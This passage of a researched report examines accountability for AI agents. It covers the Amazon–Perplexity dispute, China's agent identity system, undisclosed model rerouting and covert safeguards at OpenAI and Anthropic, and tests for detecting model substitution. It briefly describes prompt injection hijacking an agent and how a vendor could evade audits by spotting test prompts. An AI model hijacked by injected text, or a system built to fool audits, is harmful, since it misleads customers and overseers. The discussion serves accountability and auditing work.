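The ruling doesn't settle whether an agent must identify itself. It concerned a preliminary injunction, and in *Tool or Intruder* (2026) the law firm Ropes & Gray ties the holding to the facts presented. The result might differ for an agent that runs on its deployer's servers and connects to Amazon from there, because the panel put weight on the fact that Perplexity's servers did not communicate directly with Amazon's. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) says Amazon can still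 set rules for its site through its terms of service.

Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, calling the Assistant "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left the ruling in place on 10 September. Amazon then filed an amended complaint in the lower court. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports Amazon's new allegation that Perplexity told the appeals court something that its own servers contradicted. If Amazon can prove this, it may be able to challenge the description of Comet that the panel relied on. Amazon has also blocked Muse, Meta's agent, from its store.

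Both companies have a reasonable point about disclosure. A shop has to know that an agent is present before it can set sensible limits or investigate strange orders. But a shop that recognises an agent can also exclude it for commercial reasons, and Amazon launched its own agents in 2025. A customer who relies on an agent because of a disability could then lose access to the store. One compromise would be to require large shops to admit agents that identify themselves and behave properly, but the hacking laws were not written to impose such a requirement.

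Web Bot Auth would not have resolved the dispute, because signing is voluntary, so Perplexity could have left Comet's requests unsigned. It is also awkward for software that runs on a customer's own machine. If every copy of Comet contained the same private key, somebody could extract it and sign requests from any program. Perplexity could keep the key on its servers and sign there, but it would then have to check that the requests really came from Comet.

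### The gatekeeping objection

A website can check a signature by itself, but it still has to decide which services to trust. Most small businesses will leave that to a company that maintains a list. Agent Community's *Web Bot Auth, not for agents* supports the protocol but objects to Cloudflare's control over the list. To be listed, a service has to apply, comply with Cloudflare's policy and generate enough traffic, and Cloudflare removes it if the traffic dwindles. Agent Community calls this quality control for Cloudflare's customers and gatekeeping for the rest of the web. The site advertises its own verification scheme, so it has an interest in the argument, but journalist Mathew Ingram's *Does Cloudflare want to protect the web or control it?* also questions whether Cloudflare should approve agents.

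In its defence, Cloudflare argues that a website needs to know whether a visitor is attacking it, overloading it or cheating its advertisers. Knowing only whether the visitor is human helps little, Cloudflare says, because there are "wanted bots" and "unwanted humans". The standards also leave room for competition. Web Bot Auth doesn't require websites to use Cloudflare's list. Under the proposal from Guerreiro and colleagues, anyone could publish a list of services, even as a file on GitHub, and a website could add entries by hand.

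That is a good defence of the protocol but a weaker one of the lists, because many websites keep the default settings. According to the security vendor CHEQ, websites that have joined Cloudflare since 15 September 2026 block agents by default on pages with advertisements. Owners can change this, and older sites keep their existing settings. But a hotel that never opens the settings page may unknowingly turn away a customer's assistant.

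The demands on visitors could also grow. PC Gamer's *'Increasingly the distinction between bots and humans is moot'* quotes Cloudflare's own warning that once the infrastructure for anonymous proofs exists, "what gets proven can expand". These proofs let visitors show that they meet a condition without revealing who they are. A site that begins by asking for a signature might later require an account with one of a few large companies. A new assistant with a few hundred users could sign every request correctly and still be shut out because it has too little traffic to get onto the list, even though being listed would increase its traffic.

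## China's national identity system for AI agents

A Web Bot Auth signature identifies the service an agent comes from, but not the person who set it to work. China has built a national system that links an agent to a verified person or organisation but hides the name from every website, platform and business the agent deals with. Only a legal authority can recover the name, by obtaining half of the link from each of two government agencies. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which serves agents that people run on their own phones, computers or rented servers. The 2024 ID proposal largely left out such agents.

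The people who wrote the paper work for the organisations that build and run the system. Yifan He heads Red Date Technology, which helped develop the platform and owns shares in the joint venture that operates it. His co-authors work for the State Information Center (SIC), the government institute that owns most of the joint venture, for the national internet registry CNNIC, and for the government service that holds data on registered organisations. They disclose these interests and acknowledge that outsiders cannot reproduce the system, so any description of it relies on what its builders report.

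### The planned launch

The first version of the paper, from July 2026, contains no deployment data. He and colleagues planned a public launch for the third quarter of 2026, but there seems to be no public report in English or Chinese that it happened. They have promised to publish, where the government permits it, how many agents people bind, how much misuse occurs and how often the authorities trace an owner. They also commit not to treat a count of zero traces as a success, since it could mean that few people use the system.

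Several other Chinese schemes have started in the meantime and are easily confused with this one. In June the national standards administration released seven guidance documents on how agents should connect and identify themselves, according to SESEC's *China will Accelerate Agentic AI Standardization*. By late July more than 2,000 agents in key industries had received identity codes under those documents, according to Yicai's *给“AI”发身份证！国内首个智能体互联标准体系发布* (2026). Xinhua's *厦门智能体可信互联中心启动试运行* (2026) reports that the state research academy CAICT began a trial of a separate identity network in Beijing and extended it to Xiamen on 18 September. In October, IT168's *阿里云联合中国互联网络信息中心推出国内首个智能体可信基础设施平台* (2026) reported that CNNIC and Alibaba Cloud had launched a platform that relies on domain names, certificates and a tamper-proof log of registrations. None of these reports describes a link split between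 two agencies.

### Binding an agent to its owner

The system builds on China's national online identity service for people. The Ministry of Public Security, which oversees the police, runs that service under the *国家网络身份认证公共服务管理办法* (2025), rules that took effect on 15 July 2025. To enrol, a person scans an identity document with a phone and submits a facial scan, a mobile number and a password, according to Nationality For All's *China*. Websites can then confirm that the person is real without receiving their name or national ID number. TechNode's *China rolls out national online ID card platform* (2025) reported more than 16 million downloads of the service's app by the launch.

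Suppose Lin wants to bind a shopping agent that runs on her laptop. She opens SIC's application, which redirects her to the ministry's service. The ministry checks her face and sends SIC confirmation that she is a real person, along with a code called a pairwise reference. SIC always receives the same code for Lin, but any other organisation would receive a different one, so organisations cannot match their records by comparing codes. SIC then gives her a personal identifier without learning her name. She goes through this check only once.

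Next she installs a small connector program from SIC. Her agent creates a pair of keys, keeps the private key on the laptop and registers the public key with SIC. SIC issues a signed credential that links this key to her personal identifier, and CNNIC gives the agent a public address that looks like an email address. If Lin later sets up another agent, she repeats only this second stage. A company follows a similar process, but the service for registered organisations verifies it instead of the ministry.

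| Who | What they hold | What they lack |
|---|---|---|
| Ministry of Public Security | Lin's name and her reference code | Any record of her agents |
| SIC | The same code, her personal identifier, and her agents' keys and addresses | Her name |
| CNNIC | The agent's address, public key and current location online | Any link to Lin |
| A business the agent deals with | The agent's address and the proofs it has presented | Any link to Lin |

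He and colleagues call this split-knowledge binding. The two halves are separated administratively rather than mathematically, because the same reference code appears in both agencies' records and anyone with both sets could join them.

### One disputed purchase

Suppose Lin's agent downloads 200 photographs from an online picture library for 3,000 yuan, with payment due in fourteen days, and no money arrives. The library has no delivery address or bank account it could use to trace the buyer, and messages to the agent's address get no useful answer.

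When the agent placed the order, the library's software requested proof that the agent had a verified owner. The connector generated a new proof from the credential, without including Lin's name, reference code or personal identifier. The library checked the proof and stored it with the order, creating a record that links the order to the agent.

The library cannot trace the agent to Lin by itself, so it has to persuade the police or a court to act. That authority first orders SIC to hand over the reference code behind the agent, then orders the ministry to identify the code's owner, and the ministry supplies Lin's name. Only the authority learns that the agent is linked to Lin. Neither agency can tell Lin that the agent was traced to her, because SIC doesn't know her name and the ministry doesn't know that the code led to an agent.

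Lin may reply that she never ordered any photographs. The trace shows whose agent it was, but not what she told it to do. If a web page had hijacked the agent by prompt injection, the agent's key would still have produced a valid proof. He et al. argue that nobody can blame an owner for an action that her agent's key never signed, but their analysis excludes compromised devices and stolen keys. Sub-agents that share a connector also share the parent's key, so the trace identifies the group rather than the individual agent. The agent's history on Lin's laptop might settle the matter, but the system does not collect it.

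A trace could lead to someone who runs an open-weight model at home, because it does not depend on a model vendor's logs. But it works only if the agent has presented a proof or signed something, and an agent that floods a server with requests may never do either.

### How much to record

The designers of such a system can choose how often an agent must prove that it has an owner. He and colleagues describe four levels, which the table applies to Lin's purchase. A call here is one request to a service, such as to run a search or place an order.

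| Proof required | What the library could show | What its records reveal |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing beyond its ordinary logs | No activity under a verified address |
| Once per session | This agent opened the session in which the order came | When the agent visited |
| For each call | This agent made the call that placed the order | Every search, order and download that needed a proof |
| For each message | This agent sent this order for 200 photographs | The signed text of the whole exchange |

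The Chinese system requires a proof for each call, but only at services that ask for one. Frequent proofs help stop an agent quickly, because the next service that checks will reject a cancelled credential. If agents had to give a proof only once per session, a cancelled agent could presumably continue until the session ended.

In July, He and colleagues had not yet confirmed whether agents would also sign the content of their messages. This matters to the library because Lin might accept that her agent placed an order but insist that it was for 20 photographs. Signing every message would settle such a dispute, but it would also give the library an authenticated record of everything else the agent discussed. A reasonable compromise would be to sign only the final order and not the browsing before it.

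### Whether only attribution supports a legal remedy

He and colleagues argue that for harms such as fraud or breach of contract, only attribution is sufficient for a legal remedy. By attribution they mean a reliable way to trace an action to a specific person or organisation, available only through due process. They regard monitoring agents, building public reputations and preventing harmful actions as useful additions, but insufficient on their own. A victim who can see everything an anonymous agent does still has nobody to sue, a bad reputation doesn't compensate the person who was harmed, and some harmful actions will get past any preventive control.

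A lawsuit against the owner requires knowing who the owner is. The library would also have to prove what the agent ordered, and Lin would have to be able to pay. Some remedies don't require the owner's name. A payment company can reverse a transfer, a seller can keep a deposit, and Shambaugh mainly needed someone to take a post down.

The library might have avoided the loss if it had known before the deal that the owner's previous agents had failed to pay, because it would have asked for the money first. For a debt of 3,000 yuan, that knowledge would probably be more useful than being able to trace the owner afterwards, since the police may not open a case over such a sum. From the proof, the library learns in advance only that the agent has a verified owner whom the authorities could find. This may deter Lin from cheating, but it doesn't help the library judge which model the agent runs,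 whether anyone has tested it or whether it is following her instructions.

The design also makes reputation harder to build, as He and colleagues admit. The library can block one agent, but Lin can bind another, and no business can tell that both are hers. SIC can cut off all of a person's agents without learning who the person is, but only government agencies may request this. It is not yet clear which agencies qualify or how an owner could appeal. Although the design doesn't provide for it, SIC could perhaps issue a signed statement that an owner has no upheld complaints, which would give sellers some of the benefit of a reputation without revealing the owner's name.

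### Three designs for holding the link

The European Union's digital identity wallet leaves credentials with the user, who chooses what to disclose each time. Lin could prove that she runs a registered business without giving her name. If she disclosed nothing more and then failed to pay, the library could not use the wallet to find her. It could insist on a name before giving credit, but it would then hold personal data that it might leak or sell. He and colleagues also doubt that people could approve disclosures one at a time for an agent that makes thousands of decisions.

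They also point out that, in the wallet's current formats, a credential carries the same signature from its issuer every time the user presents it. A government that issued the credential and later obtained a shop's records could recognise the signature and work out who had been there. EU law forbids this kind of tracking, but the formats do not prevent it.

When the state holds the links, as in China, the authorities can trace Lin even if she refuses to cooperate. No business ever holds her name, but she has to trust the state.

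A cryptographic split would encrypt the link so that only a minimum number of key-holders could open it together. It might take any five of seven holders, for example, including courts, a privacy regulator and a lawyers' association. An official who persuaded four of them would still learn nothing. He and colleagues concede that this protects better against abuse than their own design. They object that the keys would be hard to manage on a national scale, that a legitimate trace could fail if too few holders were available, and that the state would in practice appoint the holders. The last objection is serious, because seven keys held by seven ministries would add little to the present arrangement. They used the administrative split because the national identity service already returns anonymous codes and would have had to be rebuilt for a cryptographic one, but this does not show that the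 weaker protection is good enough.

The designs can also be combined. Lin could keep her credentials in a wallet and give the library an encrypted copy of her name that could be opened only by five of the seven key-holders acting together.

To choose between user-held and state-held designs, He and colleagues ask who threatens the owner more. They favour leaving the link with the state, which they call escrow, if businesses are the greater threat, and the wallet if the state is. But where courts cannot credibly restrain the tracing authority, their advice is "do not deploy escrow here", whichever threat is greater. They decline to judge whether this applies to China. They also predict that countries with strong courts will refuse tracing requests from countries without them, which would make it harder for agents to do business across borders.

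### What records reveal without a name

An agent's activity can identify its owner even if nobody discloses a name. Flanagan notes that it may reveal a person's goals, the limits they faced and the decisions they were willing to delegate. Her examples include people who use an agent to look for affordable housing or to work out whether they can afford to retire. If Lin's agent books appointments for one household and orders supplies for one design studio, someone with those records could probably identify her. He et al. accept that no identity system can prevent this.

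A permanent address makes the problem worse because Lin's agent uses the same one everywhere, so the picture library, a pharmacy and a recruitment site could combine their records of it. Cloudflare's Hashed User ID avoids this by giving each website a different code. In reply, He and colleagues say that other parties need a stable address to reach the agent. They add that businesses never see the personal identifier that links Lin's agents, so someone who recognises her through one agent does not automatically find the rest. She could use one agent for shopping and another for her health.

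That would not hide the connection from SIC, which files all of Lin's agents under one reference code. He and colleagues acknowledge that SIC could assemble a profile of everything her agents do, and that a single order to the ministry would link that profile to her name. A separate code for each agent would prevent this but make it harder to cut off all the agents of a proven fraudster.

### Two agencies, one state

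The split protects Lin against a thief who steals one database or a corrupt employee at one agency, which a single register of agents and owners would not. But both agencies belong to the same state, and He and colleagues write that Chinese authorities can lawfully compel both. No technical control would stop an official who had the right paperwork but an improper motive. If the law allowed it, the state could also trace owners in bulk.

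The separation is even weaker in a police investigation. The police answer to the Ministry of Public Security, which holds the names, so they would need only SIC's records from outside the ministry. The ministry can presumably also tell who has signed up for an agent identity, because it creates the code that each person uses with SIC.

Abuse would be difficult to detect afterwards. Each agency may log its own step, but no oversight body currently has access to both logs, so none can review a complete trace. Tracing might also spread from serious crime to minor offences and routine surveillance. He and colleagues recommend an independent overseer, expiry dates for tracing powers and published statistics, none of which the system has yet.

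The underlying identity service was already controversial. In *China’s Draft Internet ID Measure Threatens to Tighten Online Censorship* (2025), the human rights groups CHRD and ARTICLE 19 warned that the draft rules would further restrict free expression and hinder the work of human rights defenders. Activists whose agents gather reports on a banned subject have more to fear from the police than from businesses, so hiding their names from businesses does little to protect them. In such cases, the test that He and colleagues propose would favour a user-held credential.

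He and colleagues state the objection bluntly: "state legibility of the agent economy with privacy as its business-facing surface". They answer that no law obliges anyone to bind an agent, that businesses cannot learn the owner's name, and that neither agency alone can identify an owner. They also argue that some lawful tracing is unavoidable, since no major country allows fully anonymous financial or contractual dealings online at scale. These arguments make a good case for their system over commercial ones in which the platform knows every agent's owner, but they are much less persuasive for anyone whose main worry is the state.

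How voluntary the system remains will depend on how many services demand a proof. The national online identity for people is also officially voluntary, but China Media Project found state media promoting it strongly. One article on an AI news site, Winzheng's *MIIT Notice No. 42* (November 2026), reports that China's industry ministry now requires an identity code on devices sold with built-in agents. If that is correct, some form of agent identity is already compulsory for those devices, though it is unclear whether the codes are connected to SIC's system. He and colleagues say that a legal duty to bind agents would mean reassessing whether their design is appropriate.

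### When a stand-in registers

Someone else may have wanted the photographs and paid Lin to pass the face check and then bind agents for that person to use. The trace would work as intended but end with Lin, who might know the person who paid her only by a nickname. Other real-name rules have created black markets in verified accounts, so He and colleagues expect this to happen.

Checking each person only once makes it easy to use stand-ins, since one recruit can bind any number of agents. Requiring a new face check for every agent would make this harder, but it would also burden honest owners, and face recognition fails more often for some groups of people than for others. SIC could instead investigate anyone who binds hundreds of agents, but it would have to use its ability to see all of a person's agents, which is also what makes it a threat to privacy.

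## Checking which model answered a request

The authorities can use China's identity system to find an agent's owner, but the system does not record which model the agent was running. The owner may not know either if they rent the model from a vendor. They pick a model name from a list, send text and get text back, but the vendor decides which model produces the reply and how to run it.

### Requests that went to another model

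When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, the name covered several models. A program called a router chose between them, switching to a slower reasoning model when a ChatGPT request seemed to need it (Fortune, 2025). The router broke down for part of a day, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that GPT-5 had "seemed way dumber" as a result, according to Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* (2025). In an update that Willison (2025) reproduced, Altman also promised to make it clearer which model was answering.

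The next month OpenAI began to override customers' choice of model. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), published on 2 September, announced that sensitive conversations would go to reasoning models. The news story *OpenAI to route sensitive conversations to GPT-5, introduce parental controls* quotes the company as saying this would happen "regardless of which model a person first selected", with a user in acute distress as the example. Later that month, some people who had chosen GPT-4o, an older model, noticed that a different model was answering. One user's write-up, *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, says this was discovered on 27 September through technical data that named a model called gpt-5-chat-safety.

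Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, replied the next day in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025). He said OpenAI was testing a system that could hand a single message on a sensitive or emotional topic to another model and then switch back, and that ChatGPT would name the active model if the user asked. OpenAI had announced a version of the policy on 2 September, almost four weeks earlier, but The Decoder noted that the system went beyond the acute distress mentioned then. Users got no notice at the message where a switch took place. They could not turn the switching off, and it was hard to tell when it happened, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers who accuse it of secretly switching*. In October, OpenAI began sending the sensitive parts of conversations to GPT-5 Instant instead. ChatGPT still named the model only for users who asked, according to CIOL's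 *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5 Instant to Manage Sensitive Interactions* (2025).

Similarly, in February 2026, OpenAI's automated checks looked for signs of hacking in requests to its coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, and sent risky ones to the less capable GPT-5.2. On 12 February, a paying customer wrote on *Ask HN* (2026), a discussion forum, that the service had suddenly become slower and felt different. The customer turned on detailed logging and found that the field naming the model listed a version of GPT-5.2. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, a guide for developers, explains the rerouting and confirms that it appears in the logs. When OpenAI wrote the guide, only a test version of its command-line program displayed a notice about the rerouting, but the company planned to add one everywhere.

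### The right model, running differently

Answers can also get worse when the named model does write them. On 5 August 2025, Anthropic's software began sending some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. The fault affected 0.8 percent of Sonnet 4 requests at first, but a routine change in how the company distributed traffic raised the share to 16 percent in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30 percent of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Some were affected much more than others because a conversation that reached the wrong server usually stayed there. Two other faults overlapped with this one, and one of them occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions.

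Users started complaining in early August, but Anthropic didn't open an investigation until late that month. Its report, *A postmortem of three recent issues*, explained the faults in mid-September, and Willison (2025) linked to it on the 17th. Anthropic's tests had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and its privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. Anthropic also stated that it never lowers quality because of demand or server load. Customers could not check this, because deliberately lowering quality could have produced the same bad answers as an accident.

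In April 2026 the cause was a new instruction from Anthropic for Claude to keep its final responses to 100 words or less. The company's later tests found a 3 percent drop in quality for two models. InfoQ (2026) reported that Anthropic withdrew the instruction after four days.

Two months later Anthropic weakened some answers on purpose. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5, published on 9 June, originally described a hidden safeguard against people using the model to develop the most advanced language models (quoted in Willison, 2026). Fable 5 would still answer such requests, but Anthropic would make it less helpful, for example by altering the prompt or adjusting the model's internal activity. The company expected this to affect about 0.03 percent of traffic. Customers could read about the policy on the day of release, in a paragraph of the 319-page document, but they could not find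 out whether it had affected a particular answer.

Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that researchers objected within hours, including some who usually agree with Anthropic on safety. The company apologised the next day. According to *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), flagged requests would now go openly to Claude Opus 4.8, and developers would receive a reason for each refusal. In another statement, quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic explained that a visible safeguard takes longer to make robust because people can probe it, whereas with a hidden safeguard the company could target requests more narrowly and release the model sooner.

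Disclosure has a real drawback, because someone who sees every switch between models can reword a request until none occurs. But hiding the switches misleads honest customers. A researcher comparing Fable 5 with another model could have published a poor score without knowing that the safeguard had caused it.

### What a test has to decide

In all these cases the company eventually explained what it had done, but a vendor trying to save money would have no reason to. Suppose the travel company behind the booking assistant pays a hosting firm for Llama 3 70B, a model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers set during training). The firm could answer with the 8-billion-parameter version, a cheaper model from another developer, or a quantised copy of the promised model, with its parameters rounded to save memory. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes how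 a customer might detect such a substitution.

A model's answers vary, so the test compares probabilities. For a prompt x, let P_spec(y|x) be the probability that the promised model answers y, and let P_actual(y|x) be the same probability for the service. The test chooses between two hypotheses:

H₀: P_actual(y|x) = P_spec(y|x) for all the prompts the customer might send

H₁: P_actual(y|x) ≠ P_spec(y|x) for at least some of them

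The test can wrongly flag an honest vendor (a false positive) or miss a substitution (a false negative). H₁ can be true even when the vendor hasn't cheated, because a fault like Anthropic's or a new standing instruction also changes the distribution.

The customer needs a trustworthy source of answers from the promised model. Anyone can download Llama and run it to get these answers, though doing so is expensive. Customers cannot do this with Claude or a closed GPT model, so some of the best methods are unavailable for the models that most agents use.

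### What each method can detect

The easiest method is to ask the model what it is. Cai and colleagues asked several models and their quantised copies 500 times each. The answers gave at most a family name and a developer, such as Gemma and Google DeepMind. The researchers then added an instruction telling three models that they were LLaMA, made by Meta, and the models usually identified themselves that way. OpenAI promises that ChatGPT will name the active model when asked. Its answer may be more reliable because the company can supply the right name, but the user still has only the service's own answer to rely on.

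Benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions with known answers, are better at detecting a substitute model when it is much weaker than the original. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, Llama 3 70B scored 78.2 percent and the 8B model scored 62.8. The quantised 70B model scored 77.8, and it beat the original by almost four points on a set of difficult science questions. Vendors can also make scores harder to interpret by not disclosing the temperature, a setting that controls how random the answers are, because a low score might be due to the temperature instead of a substitution.

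Another approach is to train a classifier to recognise each model's style from thousands of its answers. Sun and colleagues had earlier found that classifiers distinguish different models well, and large models from small ones in the same series fairly well. Cai and colleagues trained four kinds of classifier on 10,000 answers from each version of a model. None could distinguish a quantised copy from the original, so rounding the parameters evidently changes the style very little.

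Token probabilities carry more information than the text. A model gives every possible token a probability before writing each one. Two models might both write "room", one with a probability of 0.91 and the other 0.84. If the vendor reports these numbers, the customer can run the same prompt on a reference copy and compare them. But the same model gives slightly different numbers on different chips and software, so the customer has to decide how large a difference is suspicious. The same model's text can differ too. When Cai and colleagues set two small models to always choose the most likely token, the answers from commercial services never exactly matched those from their own copies over 100 prompts. Only seven of the eleven services they listed in March 2025 reported any token probabilities, and Anthropic's did not.

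The table summarises how well the methods work against a vendor that makes no effort to hide. It includes the two-sample test explained below.

| Method | Model from another family | Smaller model, same family | Quantised copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model | Often names the right family | Gives its size correctly less than 5% of the time | Equally unreliable |
| Benchmark scores | Clear if the substitute is weaker | Clear | Usually too close to call |
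| Text classifier | About 98% correct | About 80% correct | About 50% correct, the same as guessing |
| Two-sample test on text | Not tested | Not tested | Detects under 20% of cases for small models, more for large ones |
| Token probabilities | Clear, with a reference copy | Clear, with a reference copy | Often detectable, with a reference copy |

Cai and colleagues consider token probabilities the strongest of these methods, but still not accurate enough. Their experiments mainly measured how much these probabilities vary when the model hasn't changed, so the last row is more a judgement than a measured detection rate.

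### A two-sample test, with numbers

A two-sample test asks whether two piles of answers could have come from the same source. Cai and colleagues use a measure called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which Gao, Liang and Guestrin had earlier applied to commercial services. Let P be the promised model's distribution of answers and Q the service's. Then

MMD²(P, Q) = E[k(a, a′)] + E[k(b, b′)] − 2E[k(a, b)],

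where E means the average, a and a′ are two answers from the reference copy, b and b′ are two from the service, and k counts the positions at which two answers have the same token. If the sources are identical, an answer from one pile agrees with an answer from the other as often as two answers from the same pile agree, and the result is zero.

Real samples never give exactly zero, so the tester shuffles all the answers between the two sets many times and recalculates the measure each time. If the original value is larger than 95 percent of the shuffled ones, the tester concludes that the sources differ. An honest vendor would fail this test about 5 percent of the time.

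Suppose a prompt asks for a yes or no answer on whether a guest can cancel a booking free of charge. The promised model says yes 70 percent of the time and the substitute 50 percent. Two answers from the promised model agree with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. Two answers from the substitute agree with probability 0.5, as do one answer from each model. If the vendor always uses the substitute, MMD² is 0.58 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.08.

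If the vendor uses the substitute model for only a share s of requests, chosen at random, the service's distribution becomes (1 − s) × P_spec + s × P_alt, where P_alt is the substitute's distribution. The gap between the service's distribution and the promised model's is proportional to s, so MMD² is proportional to s². The last column shows roughly how many answers the tester needs from each source to detect the substitution 80 percent of the time.

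| Share substituted | Service says yes | MMD² | Answers needed from each source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 0.08 | 90 |
| 50% | 60% | 0.02 | 350 |
| 20% | 66% | 0.0032 | 2,100 |
| 5% | 69% | 0.0002 | 33,000 |

Halving the share of affected requests roughly quadruples the number of answers needed. At 0.8 percent, the share of Sonnet 4 requests that the fault at Anthropic first affected, this example would need about 1.3 million answers from each source. Longer answers contain more information than a yes or no, so a real test would start from a different number, but the requirement would grow in the same way. A customer whose conversation was stuck on the wrong server would have had a much better chance of detecting the fault, because nearly all of that customer's answers came from that server.

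Cai and colleagues found the same weakness in their experiments when they mixed answers from a large Llama model with answers from its quantised copy, using 25 prompts and answers of up to 50 tokens. When a fifth of the answers came from the copy, the test flagged a substitution about 5 percent of the time, as often as it would for an honest vendor.

An alarm is also hard to interpret. Cai and colleagues note that software differences can make the measure large even between two services that both run the genuine model, including one from Together.ai, a reputable host. A careful tester would therefore first measure how much honest services differ, and treat a larger gap as a reason to question the vendor.

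A positive result is weak evidence of which model wrote any single answer. Suppose a test shows that the vendor uses a substitute model for 20 percent of requests, and the travel company receives the answer "no". The chance that the substitute wrote it rises from 20 percent to only 29 percent, because the promised model often answers "no" too. If a customer later disputes that booking, the travel company still cannot tell which model wrote the answer.

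### Vendors that expect a test

A vendor can avoid detection by using a cheaper model for only a few requests. It could also recognise well-known benchmark questions, or the question "What model are you?", and send those to the genuine model and everything else to the cheaper one. This defeats any method that relies on fixed prompts. Checking token probabilities also fails if the vendor supplies genuine ones whenever it suspects an audit.

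The travel company could make this harder by testing with old booking requests, which look like its normal traffic. Those requests have no published scores, so the company would have to run the reference copy on every one. For a small company, the test might cost more than the substitution does. An industry body or regulator could spread the expense over many customers, but it would have to send its prompts through ordinary accounts, since a vendor could treat a known auditor's account differently.

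### A secret mark in the reasoning summary

If the vendor cooperates in advance, an auditor can do much better. Some reasoning models return a short summary of their reasoning along with the answer. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, October 2026) describes SUMMARK, a method that puts a hidden signal in that summary. SUMMARK treats each combination of model family and size as a separate identity.

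The auditor uses a secret key to pick a list of tokens for each identity, covering about 30 percent of the vocabulary. It then trains an adapter, a small add-on to the model, that makes summaries use the listed tokens more often while still reading naturally. The vendor switches on the adapter only for the summary, so the answer itself carries no mark. To check a response, the auditor counts the listed tokens in the summary and compares the count with what is normal for the claimed model at that length:

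Z = (C − μ) / σ,

where C is the count, μ the average and σ the standard deviation. Suppose genuine summaries of 200 tokens contain 110 listed tokens on average, with a standard deviation of 8. A summary with 62 would be six standard deviations too low, and the auditor would reject it.

Zhang and colleagues tested four models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, in seven pairings of a claimed model and a substitute. They set the threshold so that the test wrongly rejected 1 percent of genuine summaries. At that threshold, the test detected an average of 99.9 percent of substitutions on mathematics problems, 97.5 percent on general questions and 100 percent on programming tasks. The best classifier without a secret mark detected 54 to 87 percent, depending on the subject. The marks barely changed the models' scores on mathematics and programming.

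The test flagged more than 90 percent of summaries from quantised copies of three of the models. For the smallest model, with the milder form of rounding, it flagged only 11 percent on mathematics and 4 percent on programming.

Deleting words or reordering sentences hardly affected detection, but translating the summary into another language and back lowered the average detection rate on mathematics to 79 percent. Removing the mark would not help a dishonest vendor much, since the vendor needs it to appear, so forgery is the greater danger. When Zhang and colleagues trained a substitute model to imitate marked summaries, 63 percent of its forgeries passed the test in the worst pairing.

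Unlike the tests on ordinary text, this one works on a single response, but how reliable the result is depends on how often the vendor substitutes another model. If the vendor does so for half of all requests, almost every rejected summary came from a substitute. If it does so for one in a hundred, about half of the rejections are false alarms, even at a detection rate of 97.5 percent.

The test also checks only the summary. A vendor could have the promised model write the summary and a cheaper one write the answer, and Zhang and colleagues say that ruling this out would need some further link between the summary and the answer. Customers cannot run the test themselves because the auditor has to keep the key secret. SUMMARK therefore suits a vendor that has agreed to an audit, perhaps under a contract. The results come from models much smaller than the leading commercial ones.

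### A label on every response

A vendor could state with each response which model produced it, as Anthropic now does for developers. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that every response has a `model` field with the name of the model that wrote it. If a safety check stops Fable 5 from answering and the developer has allowed a replacement, the response also records which model declined, which took over and what kind of risk the check flagged. For about an hour afterward, later requests in the same conversation may go straight to the replacement. Those responses don't record a handover, so developers have to check the `model` field each time to know which model answered.

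Users of the Claude apps get a notice when the model changes and a label on the response, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*. If they turn off automatic switching, the conversation pauses instead and they choose what to do. The notice matters because the safety checks that trigger a switch also cover files, search results and stored memory, so a document the user has never opened could cause one. In some such cases, OpenAI's programming interface blocks a suspicious request instead of substituting another model. Developers then receive an error code, described in OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, so they know that the requested model did not answer.

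Labels showing which model answered a request are immediately useful to honest parties. UK AISI's *Fallbacks* explains that Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, records which model produced each output, so an evaluator can keep a replacement's answers out of another model's score. With labels, the travel company could refuse to let a weaker model confirm bookings, or find out after a complaint which model had handled the request. Labels would also have shown a ChatGPT user in September 2025 which message the switch happened at.

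The label would reach the hotel only if the travel company passed it on, and the travel company could change it first. A digital signature from the vendor would prevent such a change, but a dishonest vendor could sign the name of the promised model and run a cheaper one.

A false label is still riskier for the vendor than silence, because it is an untrue statement about a particular response, which a customer could use in a contract dispute and an employee could expose. Labels also make the statistical tests more useful. If the vendor openly marks the requests it reroutes, the travel company can set those aside and test only the responses labeled with the promised model's name. The vendor can then no longer blame a mismatch on routing, although it can still blame differences in software.

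A model's name leaves out much of what affects its answers. The name would have been correct for the Sonnet 4 requests that went to the wrong servers, for the answers that Anthropic's April instruction shortened, and for those that the hidden Fable 5 safeguard would have weakened. Cai and colleagues want vendors to state the exact version and any quantisation as well. A vendor could also add a code that changes whenever it alters its standing instructions or safeguards, so that customers would know about the change without seeing the text. Customers would still have to trust the vendor on all of this, unless the hardware provided proof of which software had handled the request.

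## Apple's Private Cloud Compute and proof of the software that handles a request

Apple's Private Cloud Compute (PCC) gives a user's device proof of which software a server is running before the device sends it anything. PCC handles the AI features in Apple Intelligence that need a larger model than a phone can run. Apple introduced it in June 2024 and began extending it to Google's data centres in June 2026. Its main purpose is privacy, but the same technique could show a customer that the promised model answered a request.

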